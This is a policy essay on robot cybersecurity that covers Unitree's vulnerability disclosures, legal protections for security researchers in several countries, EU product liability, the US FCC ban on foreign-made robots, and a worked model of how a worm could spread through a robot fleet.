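Makris and Finisterre first wrote to Unitree about UniPwn, the wormable Bluetooth flaw, in May 2025. According to BeyondMachines' *Command injection vulnerabilities reported in Unitree robots* (2025), they tried LinkedIn, GitHub and many email addresses. Unitree discussed a possible reward programme but took two weeks to create an address for security reports. British law already required makers of consumer products to publish such a contact. If Unitree was selling the Go2 to British consumers at the time, the rule had no visible effect on the company.

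IEEE Spectrum reports that Unitree stopped replying to the researchers in July, and that they published on 20 September with the flaws still unfixed. They had also tried to warn the police in Nottinghamshire, who were testing a Go2, but got no answer. Nine days after publication, Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon.

Hackaday's *Unitree Humanoid Robot Exploit Looks Like a Bad One* (2025) makes the case for publishing a vulnerability when the maker doesn't act, because owners who learn of the danger can protect themselves. In this case they could turn off Bluetooth and keep the robot on an isolated network. Publishing also gave attackers the method. Nobody has reported an attack that used it, though a hijacked robot might go unnoticed.

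Laflamme had a much better experience in 2026. He reported his G1 findings to Unitree in May, and the company verified them and fixed the cloud flaw within about two months. Paganini reports that Unitree paid Laflamme $4,000 for the Bluetooth attack and $1,000 for an attack through the robot's chatbot, and that Laflamme considered the collaboration close to ideal. But when Laflamme published his findings on 27 August, The Hacker News could find no confirmed firmware fix for either attack.

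The contrast shows that Unitree was able to cooperate, and that it did so before the EU's rules on handling reports applied. It is unclear why the company changed. The bad publicity of 2025, the approaching EU rules or different staff may have contributed. Laflamme was also already known to Unitree, since his website had published a flaw in the Go2 in February 2026.

The flaws also differed, and the cloud flaw was easier to repair. The firmware update came in September 2026, about four months after the report. In 2025, Unitree took about four and a half months after the first contact to announce that most fixes were complete. By this rough comparison, the company's communication improved far more than the speed of its difficult repairs.

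Unitree had also not fixed all its older weaknesses in the meantime. In February 2026 the hacker group AHA! publicly disclosed a flaw in how Unitree protects its firmware updates. NIST's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) records that the flaw appeared to affect every product Unitree then sold, although nobody had publicly shown how to install an altered update on a robot without the owner's knowledge.

This evidence covers only one company and comes mostly from the people who reported the flaws. It supports a duty to accept and answer reports, which would have been a very small burden on Unitree in 2025. It is much weaker evidence that a legal deadline would have produced working firmware sooner.

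### Should makers have to pay?

A bug bounty is a payment for reporting a flaw. Audrey Guinchard, a law lecturer at the University of Essex, cites research that found bug bounties 2 to 100 times more cost-effective than employing a permanent security team. Guinchard's *Towards a supportive legal environment for global cybersecurity* attributes the advantage to flaws being so varied that no single team has the skills to find them all.

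That research was on web browsers, which anyone can download for free. A G1 costs about $20,000, so far fewer people can look for its flaws, and Laflamme's $5,000 would cover only a quarter of the price. A robot maker that wants outside help might get more of it by lending out robots than by raising its bounties.

Makers' payment policies vary. Boston Dynamics' *Vulnerability Reporting* page rules out payment of any kind, and UBTECH's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* offers no permanent bounty. Guinchard notes that bounty programmes are costly and difficult to run, and that long lists of forbidden actions reduce the number of reports. The law has little reason to make bounties compulsory, but it should stop makers from paying researchers to stay permanently silent about an unfixed flaw.

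Seeking payment also creates a risk for the researcher. NextJenSecurity warns that withholding details of a flaw until the maker pays could look like extortion, and advises anyone who expects money to stick to companies with a bounty programme.

### The Volkswagen injunction

Companies and researchers can describe the same act very differently. After Makris reported a backdoor in the Go1, an older robot dog, Unitree said hackers had "illegally obtained the management key" of an outside cloud service, according to Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025). Unitree is not known to have sued anyone over it, but Volkswagen went to court in a similar dispute.

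The case concerned Megamos Crypto, a chip in car keys that lets the engine start. Roel Verdult, Flavio Garcia and Baris Ege, of universities in the Netherlands and Britain, had found weaknesses in it. The Dutch law firm SOLV (2015) says they told the chip's manufacturer in November 2012. *Volkswagen Sued Researchers To Hide Key Hacking Flaw* (The Truth About Cars, 2015) reports that Volkswagen heard only in May 2013, three months before the researchers were due to present their paper at a conference. Suppliers should therefore have to pass such reports on to the companies that use their parts.

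Volkswagen asked the High Court in London to stop the researchers from publishing the chip's secret algorithm. It sued for breach of confidence, which is a civil claim, and nobody was charged with hacking. English law generally lets people take apart a product they have bought to learn how it works. But the researchers had worked out the algorithm from a program sold by another company, and nobody could say for certain how that company had obtained the algorithm. The judge thought Volkswagen, or the algorithm's owner Thales, would probably win at trial.

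The researchers argued that publication was in the public interest. York University's *Volkswagen v Garcia et. al* quotes the judge's reply that academic free speech has a high value, but so does "the security of millions of Volkswagen cars". In June 2013 he barred the researchers from publishing the key sections until a trial.

The talk went ahead without its main technical content, and the full paper appeared only in August 2015, after the two sides had agreed to remove one sentence. The judge's concern was reasonable, because a carmaker can't replace a chip over the internet. But the order kept the details from owners, insurers and other researchers for two years, and nobody knows whether it prevented any thefts.

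A researcher who extracted a secret key from a robot could face the same kind of claim. A defence that applied only in criminal court would not protect them, so a duty on makers not to sue would have to cover confidentiality and copyright as well as hacking.

### What American law allows

The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, forbids access to a computer "without authorization". In May 2022 the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to bring charges when the evidence shows good-faith security research. To qualify, the research must be designed to avoid harm, and its results must be used mainly to make products or their users safer.

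This policy is useful, but a later administration could withdraw it without asking Congress. It does not bind state prosecutors, although Washington State's hacking law has its own exception for "white hat security research". Companies can also still sue under the federal act for damage or loss.

Copyright law can also hinder researchers, because it generally forbids breaking a digital lock that protects software, and robot firmware often has one. An exemption for good-faith security research covers devices the researcher has lawfully acquired, and other people's systems if the owner gives permission. It would probably cover breaking the lock on a Go2 bought in a shop, but not on one that belongs to the police unless they agree. The government reconsiders the exemption every three years.

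### Portugal, Belgium and Germany

Portugal has gone further and put the protection in its criminal law. Under an article added in late 2025, unlawful access and interception are not punishable if the person acted only to find vulnerabilities and improve security. The person must report at once to the system's owner and to the national cybersecurity authority, do no more than the search requires, and not disrupt the system or harm anyone. They must also delete any data they shared in the report within ten days of the repair.

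The law does not protect anyone who acts for economic gain, apart from normal professional pay. That could exclude a freelance researcher who tests a robot uninvited in the hope of a reward. Testing with the owner's consent, as in a bounty programme, is not punishable anyway.

Belgium also protects researchers by statute but restricts publication more. Researchers must send the owner and the national cybersecurity centre a first report within 24 hours of finding a flaw, and may not publish without the centre's consent. Makris and Finisterre could not have relied on this protection if they had published over the centre's objection, however long Unitree had ignored them.

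Without a clear legal exception, a researcher who reports a flaw can still be fined, as happened in Germany. In January 2024 a court in Jülich fined a programmer €3,000 for accessing a company's database with a password that the company's software contained in readable form. He had reported the flaw. The justice ministry proposed an exception for researchers in early November 2024, but the governing coalition collapsed two days later and parliament never passed the bill. The next coalition promised in 2025 to give researchers legal certainty.

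### Britain's narrow proposal

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 has no defence for researchers. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, promised a defence for people who find and report vulnerabilities responsibly, according to Computing's *Government to reform Computer Misuse Act* (2025).

Details of the defence that emerged in May 2026 disappointed many of the people it was meant to help. The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* reports that the defence would cover only scanning internet-connected systems. Only British nationals with a particular professional accreditation could use it, and about 300 of the nearly 70,000 people in the industry hold that accreditation. They would have to do the work in person and stop as soon as they found a vulnerability.

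Much of the research on robots would fall outside such a defence. UniPwn worked over Bluetooth, which an internet scan can't reach. Laflamme had to show that Unitree's cloud would decrypt a robot's key for the wrong account. A researcher who had to stop at the first suspicion could report only that the account check might be missing, and makers often want proof before they pay for a repair.

The government told The Record that it was still refining the proposal. It again promises a defence in its National Cyber Action Plan, published in December 2026, but KBY Technologies' *National Cyber Action Plan* (2026) notes that the bill that would give the plan most of its legal force has not yet appeared.

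### Guinchard's public-interest defence

Guinchard thinks most of these laws apply the wrong test, which is whether the owner authorised the access. An owner who has never heard of the researcher can't have authorised anything in advance, so the researcher learns whether the search was welcome only after what may already be a crime. Where a company has a policy, it usually calls for "proportionate" behaviour, and the company and the researcher can disagree in good faith about what that means.

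Guinchard's more basic objection to letting company policies decide is that criminal law is supposed to come from the state, and a private firm should not be able to make an act a crime by rewording its website. The owner's consent also has little to do with whether a search served the public, since the maker of a badly designed robot may have the strongest reason to refuse.

Guinchard proposes a legal defence for people who reasonably believed that their search for a flaw was in the public interest. They would have to show that they caused no intentional damage and disclosed the flaw without undue delay. She takes the model from Britain's Data Protection Act 2018, which already has such a defence for people who test whether anonymous data can be traced back to individuals. Guidelines for prosecutors, like those in the Netherlands, contain similar criteria, but a court need not follow them.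 She also wants the defence in international treaties, because a researcher, a robot and its cloud server may be in three different countries.

The British government fears that a broad legal defence for security researchers would give criminals cover too, according to The Record. An intruder caught halfway through an attack could claim to have been about to report the flaw.

In a similar English case, Glenn Mangham, a student, broke into Facebook's systems in 2011 and copied some of its source code. He said he was an ethical hacker who had planned to tell the company, and other firms had rewarded him for earlier reports. He was sentenced to eight months in prison, which an appeal court later cut to four. Guinchard's defence might not have protected him, because the court would have asked why he needed to copy the code and why he had not reported the flaw promptly.

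Her conditions depend mostly on conduct that leaves a trace, such as what the person downloaded and when they contacted the maker. A thief who sold access or planted a hidden program would struggle to meet them. Industry groups told The Record that none of the countries with less restrictive laws had reported trouble prosecuting criminals. That is mildly reassuring, but Portugal's law is about a year old, and these groups want the reform.

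Requiring researchers to report a flaw to the maker within days of finding it would remove much of the remaining risk that criminals could claim legal protection meant for researchers. The report would be dated evidence of good faith, and a criminal would have to give away a valuable secret to make one.

### Research on how a model behaves

These protections refer to security flaws and vulnerabilities. A researcher who shows that a printed sign can send a robot into the road has a good case for protection, because an attacker could use the sign. It is less clear whether the protections cover a researcher who finds that the robot's camera model often fails to recognise people in wheelchairs, because no attacker is involved. That failure puts a person in a wheelchair in at least as much danger as the sign would.

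Both researchers may need to break a digital lock, copy the model out of the robot and test it on thousands of images. In 2024 the US government refused a copyright exemption for research on bias and other harmful behaviour in generative AI. It concluded that the main obstacle was AI companies' control over access to their models, which an exemption would not have changed. If a robot's planner runs on a company's servers, the company can close the researcher's account.

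Makers' own disclosure policies are starting to cover AI models. AgiBot's policy covers control algorithms and AI models but excludes reports with no demonstrable security impact, so the company could reject the wheelchair finding. The security firm VicOne accepts reports about other companies' robots, and its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* covers perception and decision-making.

A rule that made researchers stop at the first sign of trouble would be especially unsuitable here, because one misread image proves very little about a model and a useful report may need hundreds of trials. The British proposal also leaves open whether the defence would cover tests an AI agent runs for an accredited person.

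For robots in public places, it would make more sense to protect research into any behaviour that could injure someone, whether or not an attacker causes it. The conditions on the researcher's conduct could stay the same.

### Limits on research in the street

A researcher who crashes her own robot while testing an attack in a closed garage mostly harms herself. If she tries the same attack on a delivery robot in the street, she might make it hit a cyclist or block an ambulance. The robot's owner could in theory permit the test, but could not accept the risk on behalf of passers-by.

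Physical attacks may also fall outside the laws discussed so far. Holding up a misleading sign in front of a robot probably doesn't count as access to a computer, so a researcher may not need a defence to a hacking charge. She could still break traffic law or be liable for an injury, and no protection for security research should excuse that. The Portuguese conditions would already rule out most attacks in the street, since they exclude research that disrupts the service or harms third parties.

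Makers set similar limits. AgiBot protects only people who test machines they own or have explicit permission to test. Boston Dynamics forbids testing that endangers people or disrupts other people's robots. The researcher who found that one Shark vacuum's certificate worked on another stayed within these limits when he sent commands, because he owned both machines. He came closer to breaking them when he counted which of the 674,000 other machines responded.

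Nobody can buy a Waymo taxi, and many delivery robots are not sold either, so a rule that covers only testing on researchers' own devices may leave outsiders with no lawful way to test some of the machines that pedestrians meet most often. A city could require operators, as a permit condition, to make a few machines available each year to qualified researchers, in a closed yard and with someone ready to cut the power. The operator would bear some cost, but it would also learn about flaws before attackers did.

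Researchers should be free to watch robots on the street, provided they respect the privacy of anyone they film. Filming how robots react to ordinary roadworks puts nobody in danger. Researchers should need the operator's permission to send a robot any signal or do anything meant to change how it moves.

### Telling governments about flaws

A researcher who reports a flaw to a Chinese robot maker may also be informing the Chinese state. Since September 2021, China has required makers to report flaws in their products to its industry ministry within two days of learning of them. Researchers in China need the ministry's agreement to publish a flaw before a patch is ready, and they may not share unpublished flaws with foreign organisations other than the product's maker.

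The government has enforced the rule. In December 2021 the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months because its engineers had reported the Log4j flaw to the program's developers without promptly telling the ministry.

A government can use early reports to warn hospitals and power companies, or to break into foreign machines before a patch exists. Guinchard, citing the EU's cybersecurity agency, writes that China's intelligence services alone control the evaluation of vulnerabilities there. It is hard to establish how often they have used a reported flaw for spying. Under the rule, researchers who report a flaw to Unitree risk giving it to the intelligence services, but not reporting it would leave the company's robots open to everyone else.

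The EU has faced a milder version of the same objection. In October 2023 about fifty security specialists signed an open letter against the draft Cyber Resilience Act. They warned that makers would have to tell dozens of government agencies about flaws within 24 hours, usually before a patch existed. Spies or criminals who broke into the reporting system would find a list of unfixed flaws, and the governments themselves might be tempted to use it.

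The final Act addresses much of this. Unlike the Chinese rule, it requires reports only about flaws that attackers are already using, so at least one attacker knows about the flaw before any government does. The early reports describe the flaw in general terms, and the detailed report is due only after a fix or another remedy is available. For security reasons, the national team that receives a report can delay sharing it with other countries, and in exceptional cases even the EU agency gets only an outline.

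Those safeguards make the European duty defensible, but the Act does not include the express ban that the letter had requested on governments using what they learn for espionage. Outsiders would find it hard to check whether governments obeyed such a ban, but it would still give makers and researchers some reason to believe that a report about an unpatched robot will be used to protect the people around it.

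## Would liability, import bans or voluntary standards work better?

Instead of setting security requirements for robots, a government could make companies pay when a hacked robot hurts someone, ban robots made abroad, or rely on voluntary standards and careful buyers. How well each option would work depends on why manufacturers provide too little security.

### Why buyers don't pay for enough security

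A grocer comparing two delivery robots can check the price, the battery and how much each can carry. It can't easily check whether they verify the signatures on their commands, and both makers will say their robot is secure. A maker that spends more on security therefore struggles to charge more for it. The economist George Akerlof described this problem in 1970 using second-hand cars. Buyers who can't tell good cars from bad will pay only an average price, which drives the good cars off the market. The European Parliament (2024) gave a similar reason for the Cyber Resilience Act, saying that makers supplied security updates inconsistently and users knew too little to choose secure products.

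The other cause is the externality described earlier, the harm to passers-by. To see how the two causes combine, suppose better security costs €200 per robot over its life. It saves the grocer an expected €80 in stolen goods and damaged robots, and passers-by an expected €240 in injuries. The total saving of €320 exceeds the cost, so the security is worth having. But a grocer who can judge the security will pay at most €80 extra for it, and one who can't will pay nothing.

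Liability closes this gap only if enough victims get paid. If the maker has to compensate a share p of the harm to passers-by, and the grocer pays the extra €80, the security pays for itself when

80 + 240p ≥ 200,

so p must be at least 50%. If the grocer pays nothing extra, p must be at least 83%.

In 1984 the economist Steven Shavell set out when regulation works better than liability. Two of the conditions are that the harm may exceed what the company can pay and that victims may never sue. Liability works better when the company knows much more about the risk than the regulator does. All three conditions apply to robot makers, so there is good reason to use both regulation and liability.

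### Who pays for a missing patch

Europe is about to make liability much stricter. The new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (European Parliament and Council, 2024), covers products that first go on the market or into service from 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for governments to write it into national law. Older products stay under the 1985 directive.

Anyone injured by a defective product can claim compensation from its maker without showing that the maker was careless. A pedestrian knocked down by a defective delivery robot therefore has the same right to claim as the robot's user. Software counts as a product. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts must consider cybersecurity requirements that affect safety.

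A maker can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. The directive removes this defence when the defect is due to a lack of updates needed for safety and the product was still within the maker's control, which includes being able to send it updates. The law firm Freshfields explains that the maker is responsible for a defect caused by its failure to supply a security update that it could have supplied.

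Many flaws, such as Unitree's shared keys, are already in the product when the maker sells it, so this defence wouldn't apply to them. The maker might instead argue that nobody could have discovered them with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. But the directive also refers to knowledge during the period when the maker still controlled the product, so this argument should be much weaker once a researcher has reported the flaw and the maker can still send a patch.

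The attacker's part in an accident does not reduce what the maker owes the victim. This matters because the attacker will often be anonymous, abroad or unable to pay.

The directive also covers some machines that the Cyber Resilience Act may not, such as robots that a company builds for its own use and never sells. It also covers robots sold in the year before the Act's main duties begin. Their maker may have to pay for injuries caused by a flaw it leaves unfixed, even if the Act never obliges it to patch them.

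### Proof, gaps and insolvent makers

The victim still has to prove that the robot was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. After an attack, most of the evidence is in computers that belong to someone else, and the attacker may have deleted it. The directive helps her in several ways:

- If her claim is plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. If the maker fails to do so, the court presumes that the robot was defective.
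- The court also presumes a defect if the robot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary circumstances caused the damage.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely.

The maker can try to rebut each presumption, and it is unclear how courts will apply them to hacking. A robot that carries out a forged command is in one sense working normally, so its maker could deny that it malfunctioned.

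Liability works better when the law also sets minimum requirements, as the presumption about mandatory rules shows. If the law requires a robot to reject unauthorised commands, a victim can point to that rule. Otherwise she has to argue about what level of security people are entitled to expect. The Dutch consumers who sued Samsung lost partly because no official standard existed. The EU intended the directive and the Cyber Resilience Act to work together. A passage of the Act reproduced in Prighter's *Recital 31* describes the directive as complementary and leaves the duty to supply updates to the Act.

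The directive covers only death, injury, loss of private data, and damage to property that isn't used solely for work. If an attacker stops 200 robots on a city's crossings and nobody is hurt, the people stuck in traffic can't claim under it for their lost time. The right to compensation normally expires ten years after the robot first went on the market, even if the robot is still working. A grocer that merely fails to install a patch is not a manufacturer, so a victim can sue it only under national law.

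Liability also deters a company only up to the amount it can lose. A start-up worth €2 million might sell robots that have a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of an attack that causes €50 million of injuries. The expected harm would be €50,000 a year, but the start-up's own expected loss would be only €2,000. It would have no financial reason to spend €20,000 a year on preventing the attack, even though that is less than half the expected harm. When the maker is outside the EU, victims can also claim from the importer, which may be just as small. If nobody can pay, the directive allows governments to use or set up compensation schemes but doesn't require them to.

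Compulsory insurance would do more, because an insurer could refuse to cover a robot that accepts unsigned commands. But the $100,000 of cover that American states often require for delivery robots is far too little for an attack on a fleet. Insurers also have almost no record of such attacks to base prices on, and one flaw could lead to claims from every city that uses the robot.

### The American ban on foreign-made robots

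The United States has decided to keep out new foreign-made robots. On 28 July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio and telecommunications, added "foreign-produced advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List of equipment considered a threat to national security. Most electronic devices need FCC authorisation before anyone may import or sell them, and equipment on the list can't get it. The FCC had to act once a group of government agencies convened by the White House had found an unacceptable risk (FCC, 2026). The agencies worried that the country would depend on foreign suppliers, and that attackers could spy through the robots or take control of them.

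According to Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), the ban covers machines that move on the ground, operate at a distance from a human operator, and weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms) including any docking station. To be covered, a machine must also have a sensor, a data connection of at least 200 kilobits per second, and controlling software. Delivery robots, humanoids, robot dogs and many robot vacuum cleaners qualify. The definition excludes connected road vehicles, rail vehicles, drones, underwater vehicles, medical devices and fixed industrial robots. Foreign-made drones have been on the Covered List separately since December 2025.

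The definition of "foreign-produced" comes from government purchasing rules. A robot counts as domestic if it is made in the United States and American components make up more than 65% of its total component cost. The threshold rises to 75% in 2029. The company's nationality doesn't matter. In ChinaTalk's *FCC's Adam Chan on the New Robot Rule* (2026), Chan, a national security adviser to the FCC's chairman, agrees that Unitree could build robots in an American factory.

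The ban affects only new models. Shops may go on selling models the FCC has already authorised, and owners may keep using theirs (FCC, 2026). The ban also leaves the federal government free to buy foreign robots. Congress may add restrictions. A defence bill in the House of Representatives targets humanoid robots from foreign adversaries (Cleary Trade Watch, 2026).

According to K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), the agencies cited three incidents. The first was a vulnerability discovered in early 2026 that gave access to thousands of household robots, reportedly as many as 7,000, including their live cameras, microphones and home maps. The second was UniPwn, the wormable flaw in Unitree's robots. The third was an April 2025 report of a possible backdoor in foreign-made robot dogs, apparently the one Makris found in the Go1.

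These incidents show that the security problem is real, but they are weaker evidence for a rule about where robots are made. Shared keys and a missing check made UniPwn possible, and an American manufacturer could make the same mistakes.

### How the ban nearly blocked patches

Under FCC rules in force since December 2025, the maker of a device on the Covered List may not modify it, even to fix a vulnerability. Without an exception, the robot ban would have stopped security patches for foreign-made robots already in use. On the day of the ban, the FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026) allowed software and firmware updates for those robots until at least 1 January 2029. The FCC listed foreign-made drones on 22 December 2025 but did not allow updates for them until 21 January 2026. Tom's Hardware (2026) reports that this permission was due to end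 in January 2027, but the FCC extended it by two years in May 2026.

The new date is still too early for many robots. A delivery robot bought in 2026 could work until 2034, and if the FCC let the waiver lapse, the robot would go without patches for its last five years. The European Union, by contrast, will normally require at least five years of patches for robots sold from December 2027.

The waiver also doesn't cover hardware, such as a communication chip with a flaw that software can't fix. *Covered List Roundup*, a legal alert from October 2026, reports that the FCC had just allowed hardware changes to an already authorised robot for the first time. The changes apparently applied to the Intel factory robots named in TechRadar's *The FCC has started to ban gadgets with 'foreign surveillance chips' inside*. The agency's permanent rules on such equipment are still pending.

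The maker of a new foreign model has until 1 January 2028 to ask the Department of War for an exemption. In September the FCC (2026) announced the first exemption from the robot ban, for four Husqvarna machines. Vacuum Wars' *FCC Grants First Conditional Approvals for Foreign-Produced Robots* (2026) identifies them as lawn mowers.

The exemption process is only partly about security. Sidley says applicants must disclose their ownership and suppliers, and state how many workers they will hire, how much American factory space they will add and how much they will invest. As Chan understands it, the government does not want to grant broad exemptions for production abroad, even to companies that pose no major security risk. A European maker with excellent security might therefore be denied an exemption because it has no plans for an American factory.

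### What a rule on origin can and can't do

Supporters of the ban openly want it to serve both security and American industry. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that the government acted before foreign robots became as deeply embedded as foreign telecoms equipment, which proved difficult and expensive to remove from American networks. Chan adds that a simple rule works quickly and doesn't have to name companies one by one. Goel, Inman and colleagues (*Tip of the Spear*, 2026) call the list a tool of "security-driven industrial policy" and note that it is hard to overturn in court.

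The best security argument for the ban is that a maker could deliberately misuse its own robots. Even if a robot passes every test, a government could later order its maker to send a harmful update with a genuine signature. The Cyber Resilience Act requires makers to be able to send updates, so it can't remove this risk. Ruter's bus test raised the same problem.

However, the ban addresses that risk only indirectly. According to Sidley, the definition doesn't depend on where a company designs the robot or writes its software, although the Department of War considers both when it decides on exemptions. The ban would therefore allow a robot built in Ohio from American parts to receive updates from a server in Shenzhen.

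The two approaches treat four kinds of robot very differently:

| Robot | American rule on origin | Security rule like the Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|
| New foreign model with good security and long support | Banned unless exempt | Allowed |
| American-made model whose units all share one key | Allowed | Banned until the maker fixes it |
| Foreign model already on sale, with a known dangerous flaw | May stay on sale unpatched | Maker must patch it if it sold the unit after the rule began |
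| New foreign model with a well-hidden backdoor | Banned unless exempt | Probably allowed until someone finds the backdoor |

Some evidence suggests that bans of this kind change trade. Tom's Hardware's *Foreign-made robot vacuums caught up in FCC robot ban* reports that Chinese exports of civilian drones to the United States fell by 60% to 70% in a year after the FCC listed the Chinese maker DJI. Chan credits the drone ban with more than $5 billion of investment. Neither figure measures whether attacks became less common or drones more secure.

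A government worried about foreign control of robots could require a domestic company to hold the keys that sign updates and to inspect each update before release. This would be harder to supervise than an import ban, and the company would need engineers who could recognise malicious code. But it would also cover robots assembled at home and controlled from abroad, and it would not keep out secure robots from friendly countries.

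### Voluntary standards and public buyers

Voluntary standards are cheap to introduce, and engineers can revise them faster than a parliament can amend a law, but adoption has been poor. In 2018 the British government published a voluntary code of thirteen guidelines for connected consumer products. Three years later, only about one in five manufacturers had a public way to report flaws. Parliament then made three of the guidelines compulsory as the rules on passwords, contacts and support periods described earlier. The code was mainly useful because it gave lawmakers requirements that industry already knew.

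Labels can make standards more useful to buyers. Singapore introduced a voluntary security label with four levels in 2020, and made the lowest level compulsory for home Wi-Fi routers. A trustworthy label would show the grocer which robot is more secure, but it would not give the grocer any more reason to pay for protecting passers-by. In the earlier example, even a perfectly informed grocer would pay at most €80 for security that costs €200.

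Public buyers can do better because they answer to the public. A city that buys street-cleaning robots may pay to protect the residents who walk past them, where a grocer would not. It can also negotiate terms that no individual could, as Movia plans to do for buses in Copenhagen.

Purchasing standards can also influence the wider market. The US Department of War keeps a "Blue UAS" list of drones cleared for military use. The FCC exempts drones on that list from its ban until January 2028, so the list also affects which drones civilians can buy. There is no equivalent list for ground robots.

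The main limitation is that public bodies don't buy most delivery robots. Even when they do buy them, they may neglect security, as Norwegian counties usually have when buying buses.

### Three objections to minimum requirements

The most common objection is that companies will meet the listed requirements, file the evidence and stop thinking about security. This does happen with narrow rules. Britain's password rule would probably not have covered Unitree's shared keys, and Ruter's buses had met every official requirement.

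Wording the requirements more broadly helps, for example as a duty to keep out unauthorised users by any suitable means. Liability also helps. Under the new European directive, complying with legal requirements protects a maker only if that compliance caused the defect. A company that meets every listed requirement but ignores an obvious danger can still lose in court, which gives it a reason to do more.

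A second objection is that a strict rule could put small makers out of business, because they spread fixed costs such as testing over fewer robots. This could even reduce security, because with fewer makers, one flaw would reach a larger share of the machines on the street. Vivek and colleagues' simulation of Manhattan showed the value of dividing vehicles among separate networks.

The alternatives to minimum requirements are not obviously cheaper. A small Danish robot maker would probably spend much less on meeting a patching duty than on moving production to the United States. Under strict liability, one accident can ruin a small company. Governments can lower the cost of requirements by publishing free tools and model documents, and by starting with the duties that cost least, such as checking signatures and answering reports. The new directive also lets a robot maker agree by contract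 not to pass its liability on to a small software supplier, while the victim can still claim in full from the robot maker.

Critics also object that lawmakers may write rules for dramatic attacks that hardly ever happen, diverting money from other safety improvements such as better brakes. No worm is known to have spread between robots in the field, and officials have been more concerned about Waymo's cars driving into roadworks than about them being hacked.

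In *EFF to Lawmakers*, Hoffman-Andrews, Noble and Daly (2026) of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, urge legislators to focus on demonstrated risks and to base AI security rules on established practice. They argue that stronger sandboxing (running a program where it can't reach other systems) and better monitoring could have prevented or limited the break-in at Hugging Face. Their advice concerns companies that develop the most advanced AI models, but it also fits robots well, because the known flaws in Unitree's machines mostly came from neglecting equally familiar precautions.

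The case for requiring precautions such as signature checks and secure updates doesn't depend on a dramatic attack ever happening, because the check that would stop a worm from steering a robot would also stop a stalker from watching through its camera. These precautions are also much cheaper to design into a robot than to add after thousands are in use. The objection is stronger against expensive duties aimed at one unusual attack. For example, a law requiring every slow, 10-kilogram robot to withstand a self-aiming laser would be hard to justify until someone showed that such an attack could make the robot hurt a person.

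## Would these duties stop attacks from one machine on another?

Aliman and colleagues proposed minimum requirements because they feared someone would use one autonomous machine to make another fail. Patching, adversarial testing and work with outside researchers would prevent some of these attacks. These measures would do much less against a machine that sends false information under its own valid signature.

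### Three duties against four routes

An attacker can use one machine against another in four main ways. A worm can spread from robot to robot over short-range radio. A flaw in a shared server can let someone who controls one machine reach the rest. A genuine member of a network can send the others false information. A machine can also mislead another's sensors or language model by displaying a sign, speaking or moving in a certain way.

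| Route | Patching | Adversarial testing | Work with researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm over short-range radio | Prevents it on robots that get the patch in time | Prevents it if testers find the flaw before sale | Limits it by giving the maker a head start |
| Shared server | Prevents it for the whole fleet once the maker fixes the server | Prevents it if the test includes the server | Limits it where the law lets outsiders look |
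| False information from a genuine member | Does nothing if the attacker owns the sender | Limits it by measuring how far one sender can mislead others | Limits it by revealing new methods |
| Sign, speech or movement | Limits it for known signs and phrases, does nothing about movement | Limits it for the cases testers try | Limits it by revealing new cases |

A robot that has been patched against the flaw a worm exploits can't catch the worm or pass it on. Robots that are already compromised are harder to fix because, as Makris warned, they may reject new firmware. A competent tester would probably have caught UniPwn before sale, since the encryption keys were stored in the firmware. The 2026 flaws were harder to find. Laflamme spent three months on the G1, much longer than France's basic security test allows. A researcher's report can alert the maker to a flaw before an attacker finds it,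 but the maker still has to fix it.

The three duties work best against attacks that go through a server. The flaw described in the Chaos Computer Club talk exposed every G1 connected to the internet, but a single repair on a server protects every robot, including those whose owners never install updates. To find such a flaw, testers have to examine the server as well as the robot, and outside researchers may have no legal right to do so.

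A patch helps against false information only when the attacker has to break into someone else's car to send it. An attacker who owns the sending car can alter its software again after the patch. Testing can still help a maker choose a safer way of sharing data, by showing how badly false data from one car can affect the others.

When one machine attacks another through signs or speech, retraining the victim can fix the reported case and leave similar ones open. Attacks through movement are different because the victim may be behaving correctly. If a hijacked car swerves in front of a driverless taxi and makes it brake, the taxi has no flaw to patch, and a tester would count the braking as a pass.

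### A worked example of spread

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the robots in a city share a wormable flaw. Each compromised robot infects 0.5 others a day while nearly all the robots it meets are vulnerable, and it stays compromised for 8 days, until its operator cleans it. On average it infects

R = 0.5 × 8 = 4

others. Epidemiologists call R the reproduction number. An outbreak grows when R is above 1 and dies out when it is below 1.

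If a share v of the robots have the patch, that share of the worm's attempts fails, and R falls to 4(1 − v), which is below 1 when v exceeds 75%. Operators can also bring R down to 1 without a patch by cleaning each robot within 2 days, because 0.5 × 2 = 1. *Worm Epidemics in Wireless Adhoc Networks* (2007) uses a similar model, in which devices are vulnerable, infected or immune, and infected devices receive patches at a steady rate.

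Without any response beyond the 8-day cleaning, each compromised robot adds 0.5 a day, while an eighth of the compromised robots recover. The net growth rate is 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.375 a day. An outbreak that starts with one robot therefore reaches 1,000 after

ln(1,000) / 0.375 ≈ 18 days.

Suppose the maker needs 60 days to produce a patch, roughly the time Unitree took to fix the cloud flaw that Laflamme reported. If attackers find the flaw first, the formula gives about 6 billion compromised robots by day 60, so the worm would have run out of robots weeks before the patch arrived. If a researcher finds the flaw first and reports it privately, and nobody else discovers it in the meantime, the patch is ready before the first infection.

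Operators still have to install the patch, and attackers may study it and strike on the day it comes out. Suppose operators patch 7.5% of the fleet each day from that day on. They reach 75% on day 10, and the outbreak peaks at six or seven compromised robots. If they start patching at the same rate when 1,000 robots are already compromised, the peak is about 6,500 in a very large fleet. In this example, starting early matters much more than installing the patch slightly faster.

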